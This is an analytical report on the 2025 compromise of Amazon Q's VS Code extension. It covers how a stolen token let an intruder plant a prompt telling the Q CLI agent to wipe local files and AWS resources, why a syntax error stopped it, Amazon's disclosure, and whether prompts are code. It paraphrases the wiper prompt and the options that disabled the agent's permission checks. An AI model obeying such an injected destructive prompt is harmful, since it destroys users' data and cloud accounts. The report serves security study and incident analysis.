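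Amazon could also have found the downloader before the release by comparing the new version with the previous one. GitHub can list every commit between two versions, and when Bargury compared 1.83.0 with 1.84.0 after the incident, the list included the downloader's commit.

That person would not have seen the prompt, because it was never on the main branch. To find it, they would have had to question why a packaging script downloaded a source file and overwrote the existing one, and then look up the downloaded file. The changelog would not have helped, because changes to build scripts did not need an entry.

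It is not publicly known whether anyone at Amazon compared the two releases. AWS's statement that the release included the commit "automatically" suggests that nobody had to approve each change, but someone may still have looked through the list and been fooled by the copied message.

An inspection of the finished package would have had the best chance of finding the prompt, because the package was what customers received. In the code Koi published, the prompt appears in plain English in the middle of the startup code. Someone could have found it by searching for text about deleting files, or by comparing the packaged startup code with a copy built from the source on the main branch. Amazon has not disclosed whether it inspected packages before release. If it did, it missed the prompt.

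Microsoft's automated Marketplace checks did not stop the package either, which is not very surprising. Antivirus programs mostly look for known malicious code, and the harmful part of this package was a paragraph of English passed to a legitimate Amazon program. Running the extension in a virtual machine would have shown no deletions if the machine didn't have the Q CLI, and in any case the code contained an error.

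Public accounts of the discovery suggest that none of the release checks led Amazon to the code. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) quotes an early version of Amazon's bulletin, in which AWS said that security researchers had reported a possible way to change code without approval. AWS's security team then found the commit "through a deeper forensic analysis". A spokesperson told TechTarget that staff had detected the malicious command by inspecting code, which is consistent with the bulletin, but the spokesperson did not explain how the command had gone unnoticed for several days. Amazon removed the downloader from the main branch about 27 hours after version 1.84.0 was released.

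### How skilled was the intruder?

Bargury considers the attacker sophisticated. In remarks quoted by The Stack, he noted that the attacker had separated the prompt from the downloader, copied commit details and used an Amazon automation account. He also thought the attacker had studied the build scripts, observed the project's normal activity and waited for a Sunday.

The intruder clearly understood how Amazon built the extension, since the downloader was in the right script, ran only in the right kind of build and replaced the right file. Their plan also succeeded in getting the prompt into an official release. But the build scripts were public, and Git has a standard option for reusing another commit's message and date. If the stolen token belonged to aws-toolkit-automation, anything the intruder did with it would have appeared under that account's name, whether or not they wanted a disguise.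 The only evidence that they waited for a Sunday is that 13 July was one, and the angry issue that morning could just as well suggest an impulsive decision.

The intruder also did little to avoid attention. They used the lkmanka58 account to insult Amazon Q in the project's own repository and, about twelve hours later, to make both malicious commits. They also chose a conspicuous message, "Shut it down". On 21 July, after Amazon had removed the code but before the press reported the story, the account posted a cryptic complaint in Turkish on a GitHub discussion page. The poster claimed to have noticed invisible errors, admitted to having no evidence and promised to post some soon.

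The commits do not show whether the payload was broken deliberately or by mistake. TechTarget reported that a person claiming to be the author said they had disabled the command on purpose and published it to expose Amazon's lax security. The Stack also thought the error was probably intentional. If so, we cannot judge the intruder's competence from it. If it was a mistake, the intruder worked out how to get a file through Amazon's release process but did not check that the file worked.

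The intruder seems to have been good with build systems and not very worried about being noticed. That would fit the motive the hacker gave 404 Media, which was to embarrass Amazon. The hacker also claimed that they could have done much more damage. This is credible even if the rest of their story is not, because the downloader would have fetched any file the intruder chose, including one with a working backdoor. Bargury made the same point about backdoors and seemed baffled that someone with this much access would use it "to create a scene".

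## What was the injected prompt meant to do, and why did it do nothing?

The injected code ran when a developer opened VS Code, but the command meant to start the Q CLI was faulty, so the agent never received the wiper prompt. Amazon calls the fault a syntax error but has not said exactly what it was.

### The launch command and the instruction

The replacement startup file contained one extra function. In the version that Koi published, the function runs a one-line command through the operating system and then continues with normal startup work, such as turning on crash monitoring. The extension would have seemed to work as usual while the agent deleted files in the background.

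The command consisted of the Q CLI's name, two options and the wiper prompt. One option lets the agent use all its tools without asking, and the other turns off the interactive mode, in which the user and the agent take turns. The intruder needed both because, according to the program's help text, which a developer posted on GitHub (jsamuel1, in *Update script for latest q cli releases*), a non-interactive run fails if it has to request permission for a tool. Both options are ordinary features, and Kiro Community recommends the same pair for running the agent without a conversation.

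The wiper prompt took the place of the first message a user would type. Kiro's manual for the Q CLI's successor describes this part of the command as "the first question to ask". The intruder did not change the agent's standing instructions, and the agent would have received the prompt as a request from the developer.

The prompt told the agent to return the computer to a "near-factory state", starting with the user's home directory and skipping hidden folders. The agent was to continue until it had finished, clear configuration files as well, and record its deletions in a log file in the computer's temporary folder. It was also told to find the AWS profiles stored on the machine, then list and delete the cloud resources each one could reach. The prompt gave three examples: virtual servers, stored files and the user accounts that control access to a company's cloud. For everything else, the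 agent was to consult the AWS CLI's documentation and handle errors itself.

The injected prompt told the agent to spare hidden folders, possibly for a practical reason. The AWS CLI keeps its credentials in a hidden folder, so an agent that deleted everything in the home directory would have destroyed the keys it needed to access the cloud. The intruder has not explained the choice, and it could be a coincidence.

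### The conditions for harm

For the prompt to do all its damage, five things had to be true on the same computer.

1. The developer had version 1.84.0 and opened VS Code with it. In the timeline at Zenity Labs, Amazon released the clean version at 03:58 UTC on 19 July, about 31 and a half hours after the compromised one. In the United States, that was from Thursday afternoon to Friday evening. Some people will have kept 1.84.0 for longer because they had turned off automatic updates or did not restart the editor. Koi's figure of five days starts with the commit on 13 July, when no customer had the code.

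2. The Q CLI was installed and signed in. On Windows, according to Kiro Community, the Q CLI needed the Windows Subsystem for Linux, a Linux environment that runs inside Windows. An extension running in Windows itself would not normally have found it.

3. The command was valid. This is the condition that failed.

4. The language model obeyed. Nobody appears to have published a test of this prompt on the model that the Q CLI used in July 2025. A model that refused, or merely asked whether the user was sure, would probably have ended the run, since nobody was there to answer. In the attack on the Nx build tools a month later, AI agents followed some malicious prompts and refused others.

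5. The machine held working cloud credentials with permission to delete things. Only the cloud deletions depended on this. The credentials did not have to be in the AWS CLI's file. In Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution*, a report on a later flaw in the same extension, the researchers warned that programs started by an extension often inherit its whole environment, which can include cloud keys.

The Marketplace's figure of 964,000 installs is therefore only a very loose upper bound on the number of computers at risk from that source. If, for illustration, a tenth of those installs received 1.84.0 and a tenth of those computers had a signed-in Q CLI, that would leave 9,640 computers, and the model might not have complied even on those. The real proportions are not public.

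The number of computers is also a poor measure of the damage. Quinn responded to the install figure by saying that a single installation would have been enough for a catastrophe. This is fair if that computer held an administrator's credentials.

### The syntax error

In an early version of its bulletin, Amazon described the code as improperly formatted. AWSInsider took this to mean that the prompt's structure had kept Amazon Q from interpreting it. That is unlikely, because a prompt is plain language and a model can usually follow even badly punctuated English.

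Amazon was more precise in its entry for CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. In the entry, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), Amazon describes the code as "inert" but also states that it executes when the extension is launched. The syntax error then prevents it from successfully calling the Q CLI.

This makes it fairly clear that the error was in the command for the Q CLI. The replacement file was written in TypeScript, which packaging tools translate into JavaScript before the editor can run it. Those tools normally stop at a syntax error. If a broken file had got through, VS Code could not have loaded it, and none of the injected code would have run. But the extension treated the command for the Q CLI as plain text, so nothing would have checked it until the operating system tried to run it.

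One possible reason the prompt did nothing is that the injected command left out the word "chat". The help text that jsamuel1 posted lists both options under the Q CLI's "chat" subcommand, and Kiro Community's example includes the word. A command-line program will often print an error and exit if it does not recognise an option at that position.

No source confirms this explanation, and it may be wrong. An AWS employee, Mesaroš, announced in *Amazon Q Developer CLI 1.7.3* that users could start a chat by typing the program's name alone. Kiro's manual gives the same default for the successor. Only a test on the July 2025 version of the Q CLI can show whether it also accepted the two options without the subcommand.

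The CVE entry also reconciles conflicting accounts of whether the code ran. A BleepingComputer article copied on mbgsec mentioned reports that the code had executed without causing harm, although Amazon said it wouldn't run. The injected function ran on customers' computers and tried to start the agent, but the attempt failed. When AWS wrote in its bulletin that the malicious code "cannot execute", it must have meant that the code could not carry out its purpose.

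In Koi's copy of the code, the function was set to print "Starting..." once the command had ended, whether or not it had succeeded. This may have added to the confusion, since anyone who saw that line in the editor's developer console could reasonably have thought that the agent had been launched.

AWS still told customers to remove version 1.84.0 from use, which was sensible even though the injected code had failed. If the fault was in how the command invoked the Q CLI, a different version of the CLI might have accepted it, and developers update the extension and the CLI separately.

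### The claim that the error was deliberate

The claim that the wiper was broken on purpose comes only from the hacker. HackMag's *Hacker Injected Data Destruction Commands into Amazon’s AI Assistant* quotes the hacker calling it a warning, meant to test whether Amazon would publicly admit the problem. SC Media attributed the claim to the prompt's creator without endorsing it, which seems right.

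A little evidence supports the hacker's claim that the failure was intentional. They told 404 Media that the code would not work, and the story appeared on 23 July, hours before Amazon published its bulletin, so they knew about the defect, or guessed it, before Amazon described it publicly. But version 1.84.0 had by then been out for almost six days, long enough to notice that nothing had happened. Someone who had meant to destroy data would also have good reason, legal and otherwise, to call the failure intentional.

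The prompt itself is consistent with either explanation. It includes instructions to keep a log, handle errors and use reference documentation. A dummy would not need these, but they could have been added to make a warning look convincing.

Whatever the motive, the same access allowed attacks with fewer obstacles. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* includes the hacker's own examples, such as direct deletion commands or a program that steals information. These need neither the Q CLI nor a model that follows the prompt, so most of the five conditions above would not have applied.

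### What the severity scores measure

Amazon scored the vulnerability 4.0 under version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 5.1 under version 4.0. Both scores count as medium on the system's scale of 0 to 10. The second is higher because the two versions calculate scores differently, though Amazon rated the harm the same in both.

A CVSS score combines how easy a flaw is to exploit with how much harm it does. Amazon rated this one easy to exploit, with no special privileges and no action by the user required. For harm, it entered a low effect on integrity (whether data and software remain unaltered) and none on confidentiality or availability. Under version 3.1, these ratings give

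exploitability 2.52 + impact 1.41 = 3.93,

which the rules round up to 4.0.

Wiping a computer severely affects availability, so Amazon was clearly scoring the code on how it behaved rather than how its author intended it to behave. The table shows how much this choice affects the score, using the same formula and Amazon's other ratings and changing only the harm. "Scope" records whether the damage spreads to a separately controlled system, such as a cloud account.

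| | As Amazon scored it | Working wiper, local files only | Working wiper, cloud account too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Low | High | High |
| Availability | None | High | High |
| Scope | Unchanged | Unchanged | Changed |
| Score (version 3.1) | 4.0 | 7.7 | 9.0 |

The last of these would count as critical. Amazon's choice is defensible, since the score is meant to help customers decide how urgently to deal with the software they have. But neither score measures how many people received the extension, how serious it was that an outsider could add code to an official release, or what else that outsider could have added.

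The scores also come only from Amazon. NVD's *CVE-2025-8217 Detail* (2025), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, repeats the 5.1 and marks the government's own assessment as not yet provided. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" in a short evaluation that it added to the CVE entry. CISA added this about 13 hours after Amazon published the entry, so it probably reflects the absence of reported attacks and not an investigation.

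### Was anyone harmed?

Amazon has said from the beginning that no customer resources were affected, and a spokesperson repeated this to Fortune (2025) in December. Read strictly, the statement is about the code's effects, not its presence. Amazon acknowledges in the CVE entry that an intruder's code ran on some customers' computers. A customer might well regard that as an impact, but whether the code deleted anything is more important.

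On 23 July, Quinn doubted that Amazon could know whether the prompt had deleted anything. The prompt told the agent to record its deletions in a file on the machine it was erasing. Nothing in the prompt would have sent a report to Amazon, and Amazon could not search temporary folders on its customers' computers. Quinn concluded that Amazon was assuming either that nobody had run the malicious version or that the hacker was bluffing.

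This was a strong objection when he made it, because Amazon had not yet publicly explained why the code failed. The syntax error largely answers it. If the command is invalid on every computer, the agent never starts and the prompt never reaches a model. Amazon can establish that by reading and running the code, without knowing anything about individual customers.

The weak point in this answer is its claim about "every computer". Developers had different versions of the Q CLI on different operating systems, and the way the program handled commands had changed during the year. Amazon has not published the error message or said which versions it tested. Its conclusion is probably right, but outsiders cannot verify the tests.

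No developer is publicly known to have blamed the compromised extension for lost data, which is further evidence that the prompt did nothing. Someone whose home directory or production servers vanish notices almost at once, whereas a stolen password can go unnoticed for months. The incident was also widely reported, and the affected version was easy to identify.

One official-looking source, MITRE ATLAS (2026), does describe deletions. This catalogue of attacks on AI systems, run by the US non-profit MITRE, added the incident as case AML.CS0047 on 30 January 2026. The case summary repeats Amazon's finding that the code failed, but the last of the seven attack steps listed says the prompt "caused" the agent to delete files and cloud resources. The two steps before it also describe the agent as deployed and given the prompt.

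The case cites no evidence of deletions, and it names AWS as the source of the report. The final steps most likely describe the intended attack, written in the past tense to match the rest. The mistake matters because other databases copy the steps. PromptRiskDB's *Code to Deploy Destructive AI Agent Discovered in Amazon Q VS Code*, for example, reproduces the case as a timeline, and a reader who skips to the steps could conclude that the wiper worked.

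An independent test would come closest to settling the matter. HackMag noted that journalists had found an archived copy of version 1.84.0, and AWS published a cryptographic hash that lets anyone confirm they have the right file. A researcher could install it on disposable machines with the versions of the Q CLI in use that July and record what happened. If the command failed on all of them, readers would not have to rely on Amazon's or the hacker's account.

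Amazon may also have evidence that Quinn's objection does not account for. The Q CLI's language model runs on Amazon's servers, so a successful call would have sent the wiper prompt to Amazon. If Amazon keeps the text of requests, it could have searched them for the prompt, but it has not said whether it did.

Customers could have checked their own systems too. The Information's *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* pointed out that an earlier advisory would have let them scan their computers immediately. Finding the wiper's log would have been strong evidence of harm, but its absence would have proved little, because many computers clear the temporary folder when they restart. Cloud records last longer. AWS's CloudTrail automatically logs actions such as shutting down a server or deleting a user, but by default it doesn't log when individual stored files are deleted.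 Its standard history covers only 90 days, so by now only customers who saved their logs from July 2025 could still check.

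## What did Amazon do and disclose, and are the criticisms fair?

Amazon released a clean version of the extension about 31 hours after the compromised one, but it told the public nothing for almost five more days. Its first security bulletin, published on the evening of 23 July, about 11 hours after 404 Media's story, gave the impression that no customer had received the malicious code. Amazon corrected this two days later. It fixed the extension quickly and competently, but its silence is much harder to defend. Some of the other complaints go further than the evidence supports.

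### From the repair to the CVE record

The first three times below come from Bargury's timeline at Zenity Labs, and the rest from Amazon's own bulletins and CVE record.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July, 23:21 | Amazon removed the downloader from the main branch |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon released version 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media published its story |
| 24 July, 01:00 | Amazon published AWS-2025-015, the bulletin on the extension |
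| 26 July, 01:00 | Amazon revised that bulletin and published AWS-2025-016, on CodeBuild |
| 30 July, 00:34 | Amazon published the record for CVE-2025-8217 |

Amazon dates its bulletins in Pacific time, so the two evenings are dated 23 and 25 July there. Amazon removed the downloader on a Friday afternoon, Pacific time, and released the clean version just before nine that night. This timing and the three reviewers on the removal suggest that the people involved understood how serious the problem was.

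Amazon has not said when it revoked the stolen token. Every version of the bulletin lists that step before the removal of the code, so Amazon had presumably revoked the token by 18 July. Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant* reported that AWS also seemed to have changed its guidelines for managing contributions that day, but not what the change was. Rosario Mastrogiacomo of the security company Sphere Technology Solutions told ReversingLabs that AWS "took the right first steps" by revoking credentials and releasing a fixed version. That seems right, because the intruder could have put the downloader back if Amazon had cleaned up the code but left the token working.

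Some press reports give other dates, and the errors change how Amazon's conduct looks. BleepingComputer reported, in an article copied on mbgsec, that Amazon heard from security researchers on 23 July and released version 1.85.0 the next day, which would mean that Amazon acted only after the press had. The repository's public record dates the release to 19 July. BleepingComputer may have inferred the release date from Amazon's bulletin, which described the fix without dating it. AWSInsider erred in Amazon's favour by dating the bulletin to 19 July. AWS gives the publication date as 23 July, and SC Media and The Information reported at the time that the bulletin came out on Wednesday evening, which was the 23rd.

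### How the bulletin changed

Amazon rewrote its bulletin on the extension at least twice. Copies of the original survive, and SC Media quoted from it. AWSInsider and BleepingComputer quoted a different version on 25 July, and the current version dates from that evening.

| | Original, 23 July | Quoted in the press on 25 July | Current, from the evening of 25 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened to the code | A modification "was attempted" | Researchers reported "a potential for unapproved code modification", and AWS then found a commit | An intruder committed malicious code, which went into a release |
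| Effect on customers | The issue "did not affect any production services or end-users" | None, because the code was badly formatted | The code "was distributed with the extension" but failed because of a syntax error |
| How AWS found out | A report from security researchers | The researchers' report, then forensic analysis | An investigation of the CodeBuild weakness |

The original claim about end users is defensible if it meant only that nobody had lost anything. But in the same notice Amazon listed version 1.84 as affected, and customers had that version on their computers. Anyone who read the notice that evening could reasonably have concluded that an attempt to change the code had failed. iTnews noticed the change in Amazon's account when the company acknowledged that the code had reached users.

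It is not clear why Amazon got this wrong. It had removed the downloader and rushed out a new release five days earlier, so someone at the company almost certainly knew that 1.84.0 contained the code. Whoever wrote the bulletin may not have known, or may have been choosing their words carefully with a news story already out.

Amazon deserves some credit for correcting itself within 48 hours, especially because the correction made it look worse. But it replaced the text without explaining what had changed. The page has a single update date, and a reader today will find no sign that Amazon once called the change an attempt.

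### The statement to the press

Amazon also gave reporters a statement, which Tom's Hardware printed on 24 July. A spokesperson said AWS had "quickly mitigated an attempt to exploit a known issue in two open source repositories" and had confirmed that no customer resources were affected. The spokesperson added that customers could install the latest version "as an added precaution".

"Attempt" was misleading here too. The spokesperson was describing an attempt to alter the extension's code, and the intruder did alter it.

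Amazon's press statement gave weaker advice about updating than its security bulletin did. SC Media reported from the bulletin's 23 July text that customers had to update to resolve the issue, and since 25 July AWS has told them to stop using every installation of 1.84.0. When BleepingComputer added the press statement to its article on 26 July, the statement still called updating an "added precaution". A developer who read only that article would have thought the update optional.

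The phrase "known issue" attracted the most criticism. On Last Week in AWS, Quinn translated it as "we knew about the problem, didn't fix it in time". Amazon has never explained the phrase. It may have been referring to the CodeBuild weakness, which the Chinese researchers had reported before the spokesperson gave the statement. If so, the issue was known on 23 July, but not necessarily on 13 July, when the intruder planted the code. The Stack called the same weakness a "zero day", a flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has a fix, and often before the maker knows about it.

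Amazon has not published the date of the researchers' report, which would show whether Quinn was right about CodeBuild. His broader point has better support. Halborn had warned in 2023 about GitHub tokens in CodeBuild that had more permissions than they needed, so Amazon knew of the general danger long before the attack, whatever its spokesperson meant.

### What CVE-2025-8217 refers to

Amazon gave two different impressions of the incident's CVE number on the same evening. A CVE number is supposed to give everyone the same name for the same flaw.

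In its revised bulletin on the extension, AWS assigned CVE-2025-8217 to the extension. But in the CodeBuild bulletin, AWS described the memory weakness and the theft of its own token, then wrote, "We have assigned CVE-2025-8217 for this". Most readers would take "this" to mean the weakness in CodeBuild.

In the vulnerability record, as reproduced by GCVE, Amazon classified the problem as embedded malicious code, listed the Amazon Q extension as the only affected product, and gave upgrading to version 1.85.0 as the remedy. NVD carries the same description. Neither entry mentions CodeBuild, a memory dump or a stolen token.

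Reporters had little chance of getting this right. Amazon reserved the CVE number about three hours before it published the two bulletins of 25 July, but took another four days to publish the CVE record. In the meantime, The Stack ran two articles that treated the number as CodeBuild's. The longer one, dated 29 July, refers to "CodeBuild's CVE-2025-8217", and some later accounts may well have drawn on it.

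The mix-up matters because security teams use scanners that look for software with known CVE numbers. A scanner can use this number to find a leftover copy of version 1.84.0, but it will not detect that a company's own CodeBuild projects are building strangers' code with a powerful token. AWS gave no other CVE number in the CodeBuild bulletin, so customers had to read the bulletin to learn of that danger.

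### The five days of silence

AWS published its first bulletin four days and 21 hours after releasing version 1.85.0. The Information's Kevin McLaughlin wrote that a public advisory is standard practice in the software industry, and that AWS spokespeople had yet to explain on the record why the company had not issued one earlier. A former AWS manager told him that the lack of communication was arguably a bigger misstep than the malicious code.

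The best defense of Amazon is that the code didn't work. Most customers would receive the clean version automatically, and a public warning might have caused a lot of alarm over something harmless.

The strength of this reply depends on what Amazon knew at the time. Amazon did not mention any fault in the code in its original bulletin, and the explanation about bad formatting appears only in the text that the press quoted on 25 July. If Amazon had tested the code by 19 July and found that it couldn't start the agent, its silence put nobody at much risk. Otherwise, it left customers with what might have been a working wiper and trusted automatic updates to reach them in time. The people who most needed a notice were those the updates would not have reached, because they had turned updates off or used a modified copy of the extension.

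Amazon may also have waited because CodeBuild was still vulnerable. Amazon has not given this reason, so it is speculation, but it would be a respectable one. Thousands of other projects might have been open to the same theft, and an early announcement could have shown attackers where to look. AWS thanked the Chinese researchers for working with it through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw and the maker of the product normally withhold the details until a fix is ready.

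This could justify holding back the CodeBuild bulletin. It is a much weaker reason for silence about the extension, because a notice to remove version 1.84.0 did not need to mention CodeBuild. Amazon's bulletin of 23 July did not mention it, and Amazon could have published the same few sentences on 19 July.

Even a short notice would have prompted people to investigate. Bargury published his reconstruction on mbgsec the day after 404 Media's story, but he listed the intruder's way in as unsolved. In a follow-up on mbgsec, he said Amazon's explanation confirmed a suspicion, so a capable researcher could guess at the method within days but not demonstrate it.

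Secrecy about CodeBuild also left customers exposed. At least one attacker already had the technique, and The Stack reported that several apparently did. Customers could have protected themselves before Amazon's fix by turning off automatic builds of strangers' pull requests, as AWS told them to do on 25 July, but they first had to know about the problem. Reasonable security teams disagree about when warning customers is worth the risk of tipping off more attackers, and a week's delay would not be unusual.

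Amazon was presumably going to publish something about CodeBuild, given its arrangement with the researchers, but it is unclear whether it would have disclosed the extension's compromise if 404 Media had not reported it. Amazon's bulletin came out 11 hours after the story, had little detail and was partly wrong. Amazon reserved the CVE number two days after that, although it assigns such numbers itself and did not have to wait. This looks more like a reaction to the story than a planned announcement. The Information concluded that, if the hacker really was testing whether Amazon would admit to the compromise, "AWS failed the test". That criticism seems fair, even if one doesn't accept that an intruder had any standing to test Amazon.

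Quinn also objected to how Amazon withdrew version 1.84.0 from the Marketplace: "No changelog note. No security advisory. No CVE." Amazon was right to withdraw it, and the advisory and CVE number both followed within a week of his post. The missing changelog entry is a smaller failing, since few people read a changelog before an automatic update. But adding a line would have taken Amazon almost no effort, and it would have given anyone who updates by hand a reason to hurry. The removal of the downloader was public, as pull request 7710 in the extension's repository, but nobody would have come across it without knowing what to look for.

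### Did Amazon learn of the breach from a reporter?

Quinn wrote that Amazon found out "because a reporter asked questions". This is unlikely, because Amazon removed the downloader more than four and a half days before 404 Media published. Reporters usually ask for comment before publication, so an enquiry that early is possible, but nobody has reported one.

Amazon says security researchers alerted it. The wording changed between versions of the bulletin, but this explanation stayed broadly the same, and it fits the credit AWS gave to the Institute of Information Engineering. The timing is still odd, because Amazon removed the downloader only about a day after it shipped. The investigation may have reached the extension just then, or someone may have noticed something strange in the new release. In the CVE record, Amazon entered "unknown" in the field for how the problem was discovered,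 though that may just be the form's default.

Quinn's complaint is fair on two points. Customers learned of the compromise from a reporter, as he did, and by Amazon's account the first warning came from outside the company, not from its own monitoring. But his jokes about careless reviewers depend on the mistaken belief that somebody merged the hacker's pull request.

### The deleted evidence

The Stack reported that AWS appeared to be "actively removing public evidence of the incident". A good deal did disappear, including the "stability" tag, the abusive issues about Amazon Q and the lkmanka58 account.

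There were good reasons to remove at least some of this. While the tag existed, anyone who built the extension from an old copy of the packaging script could have downloaded the wiper prompt again. The issues were mostly insults. Either the account's owner or GitHub could have closed the account, and no public evidence shows which did.

Such deletions are also common. In *The Forensic Trail On GitHub*, their slides for the Black Hat Europe security conference, McCarthy and Cohen (2025) of Wiz list deletion by both defenders and attackers among the usual difficulties of investigating incidents on GitHub. They treat deleted users and missing logs as clues.

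The pull request used to steal the token would be a real loss, because it would show other CodeBuild customers what to look for in their own projects. Nobody has established that Amazon deleted it, and the intruder could have erased the important commit without Amazon's help, so the accusation of a cover-up is unproven. But Amazon could have taken down any dangerous material and still published a list of what it removed, which it did not do.

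### Bargury's five questions

The security researchers The Stack interviewed wanted a full post-mortem, a detailed public account of what went wrong and why. Amazon published part of one. In its bulletins, it explained how the theft was done, admitted that the token had too much access, identified the bad version by its hash and gave a reason for the code's failure. Many companies disclose less, but Amazon did not give a timeline, explain how its release process had let the downloader through, or say what it would change in that process. Cline, which makes another AI coding assistant, later published a post-mortem of its own compromise, which shows that a company can do so.

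Bargury put five questions to AWS in The Stack's article of 29 July. Amazon has not fully answered any of them.

| Bargury's question | What Amazon has made public |
|---|---|
| When did the attacker take the GitHub tokens, and through which pull requests? | Nothing |
| What permissions did the token have, and did it work across all of AWS's GitHub organisation? | That it had write access, was "inappropriately scoped" and belonged to a configuration affecting two repositories |
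| Which AWS repositories were open to the CodeBuild attack, and for how long? | The two that the intruder reached; in January 2026, four others with a faulty filter |
| What did AWS ask GitHub to delete, besides issues? | Nothing |
| How did AWS find the theft, and what searches did it run? | General advice to check GitHub logs for unusual activity by CodeBuild's credentials |

Wiz's later takeover is only indirect evidence about the July token's permissions. The token Wiz took worked on several repositories, and Wiz worked out that the faulty filters exposed three more GitHub accounts, including an AWS employee's personal account. Amazon's projects therefore did use credentials that reached well beyond a single repository. This makes Bargury's worry reasonable, but the July token may have had narrower access.

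The list of four repositories is also an incomplete answer to his question about exposure, because the audit AWS reported in January was about the faulty filters. AWS did not say how many of its projects had been building pull requests from strangers before July 2025, or for how long.

Amazon had a fair reason to withhold some of this at first. The pull request that stole the token presumably contained working attack code, and Wiz showed in August that the memory protection still had a gap. That reason mostly stopped applying in January 2026, when Wiz published an account of the technique, because Amazon had closed the gap by then. It never applied to the date of the theft or to what the token could access, since Amazon had already revoked it. AWS promised to update both July bulletins if it had more information to share, but the one on the extension has not changed since 25 July 2025.

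The question about searches may be the most useful to other companies. Those that ran CodeBuild with a similar configuration would like to know whether the same thing happened to them, and advice to "look for anomalous activity" does not help much if the stolen token belonged to an automation account that commits code all day.

### What European law would now require

A company that discovered such a compromise today would have to meet legal deadlines for reporting it in the European Union. The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of hardware and software products, began on 11 September 2026, so they did not apply to Amazon in July 2025. According to the European Commission's web page on those duties, *Cyber Resilience Act*, manufacturers must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a severe incident affecting the security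 of their products, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

The compromise of Amazon Q would almost certainly have counted as severe. Under the European Union's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* (2024), an incident is severe if it has led, or could lead, to the "introduction or execution of malicious code" in a product. The syntax error would have made no difference, because introduction alone is sufficient. The accompanying explanatory text gives the example of an attacker who gets malicious code into the channel a manufacturer uses to release security updates.

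It is less clear whether the law covers a free, open-source extension. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) excludes open-source software that its manufacturer does not monetise. AWS sold subscriptions to Amazon Q Developer, so the extension would probably have counted as a commercial product. Its age would not have exempted it from the reporting duties. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre explains in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) that these duties also apply to older products still available on the EU market, although the act's design rules do not.

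The act covers cloud services only if a product needs them for one of its functions, and the extension did not need CodeBuild to run on a customer's computer. A separate EU directive covers the security of cloud providers.

The deadlines would have been tight if they had applied in July 2025. Amazon knew about the malicious code by 23:21 UTC on 18 July at the latest, when it removed the downloader. It would have owed the early warning by 23:21 on 19 July and the fuller notification by 23:21 on 21 July, two days before 404 Media's story. The final report would have been due by about 21 August.

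These reports go to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, not to the public. The manufacturer must separately inform affected users, and where appropriate all users, of the incident and anything they can do about it. Article 14 sets no deadline in hours for this, but the authorities may inform users themselves if the manufacturer does not do so "in a timely manner". A regulator would have had to decide whether five days was timely for code that did not work.

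The act also allows for the possible conflict between warning users and protecting an unfixed flaw. A manufacturer can tell the authorities how sensitive its information is, and in exceptional circumstances the team that receives the report can delay sharing it with other countries. Amazon could therefore have reported the stolen token promptly and in confidence while it repaired CodeBuild. Its final report would have had to cover the incident's severity, its likely root cause and what Amazon did in response. Bargury asked for much of the same information, but the act does not require the manufacturer to publish that report.

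## In what sense is a prompt executable code, and can review catch a malicious one?

A prompt works like executable code when a program that can run shell commands acts on it. The wiper prompt was meant to work this way. A person who read it would almost certainly have rejected it, because it contained explicit instructions for an agent to delete files and cloud resources. Subtler prompts are much harder to catch. Automated detectors of malicious instructions still miss some and raise many false alarms.

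### When text is part of a program

Suppose two copies of an agent have the same code but different built-in instructions, and one tidies a folder while the other deletes everything in it. The instructions, like the code, determine what the agent does, so they need the same protection against malicious changes.

Liang, Lin and colleagues made this argument more precise in *Prompts Are Programs Too!* (2024). They started from an existing definition of a program as a set of specifications that may take varying inputs and that a computing device can execute or interpret. They argued that a prompt qualifies if it accepts varying inputs and a language model interprets it inside a piece of software, which excludes a question that someone types into a chatbot once.

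The wiper prompt fits this definition reasonably well. Its wording was fixed, but the agent would have applied it to whatever files and cloud accounts it found on each computer. If a developer had typed the same paragraph into a terminal once, it would have been a request rather than a program, though it could have done the same damage. The definition therefore helps a company decide which texts it should manage as software, but not which ones are dangerous.

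An instruction to an agent with a shell can lead it to run any command the user could type. That makes the instruction more like code than a search query, which is also text that software responds to but only selects among results. Confirmation prompts narrow the range of commands the agent can run, which is why the intruder's command turned them off.

### How prompts differ from ordinary code

*Promptware Engineering* (2025) traces the differences between prompts and ordinary code to the language and the runtime environment, which is whatever carries out the instructions. Ordinary code has strict syntax and runs on software built to follow it, whereas a prompt is in natural language and a model interprets it.

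The same prompt can therefore produce different behavior when the model changes. Developers often write separate prompts for different models. According to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, the open-source agent OpenCode chooses among nine base prompts according to the model's name. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the prompt for GPT-5.2 had an explicit rule against making commits, and the prompt for GPT-5.5 did not. A reviewer who has checked a prompt for one model can't assume that it is safe with the next.

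The agent also chooses its commands at run time, so a reviewer of the wiper prompt could have seen its purpose but could not have listed every command the agent would run.

Finally, compilers and type checkers reject code with certain kinds of mistakes before anyone runs it, but they don't check prompts. *Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) describes a prompt that a developer changed to request code in chunks of 150 lines, although its last line still asked for the next 400. The ordinary build process would not catch this inconsistency.

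These differences make a prompt a rather unreliable program. A model may misunderstand an instruction, ask a question or refuse. Liang and colleagues interviewed 20 developers and found that even those who had written dozens of prompts struggled to predict how a model would respond. For *MalSkillBench* (2026), Guo, Jia and colleagues generated malicious add-ons for coding agents and ran them in an isolated environment. The intended harm occurred in 94.5% of the attacks written as code but only 75.8% of those written as instructions. Even at the lower rate, an attack that reached thousands of computers could succeed on many of them.

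### A one-sentence change to a cleanup instruction

A coding agent's built-in prompt might include the instruction "When you finish a task, delete the temporary files you created." Someone could change it to "When you finish a task, delete any files the project no longer needs."

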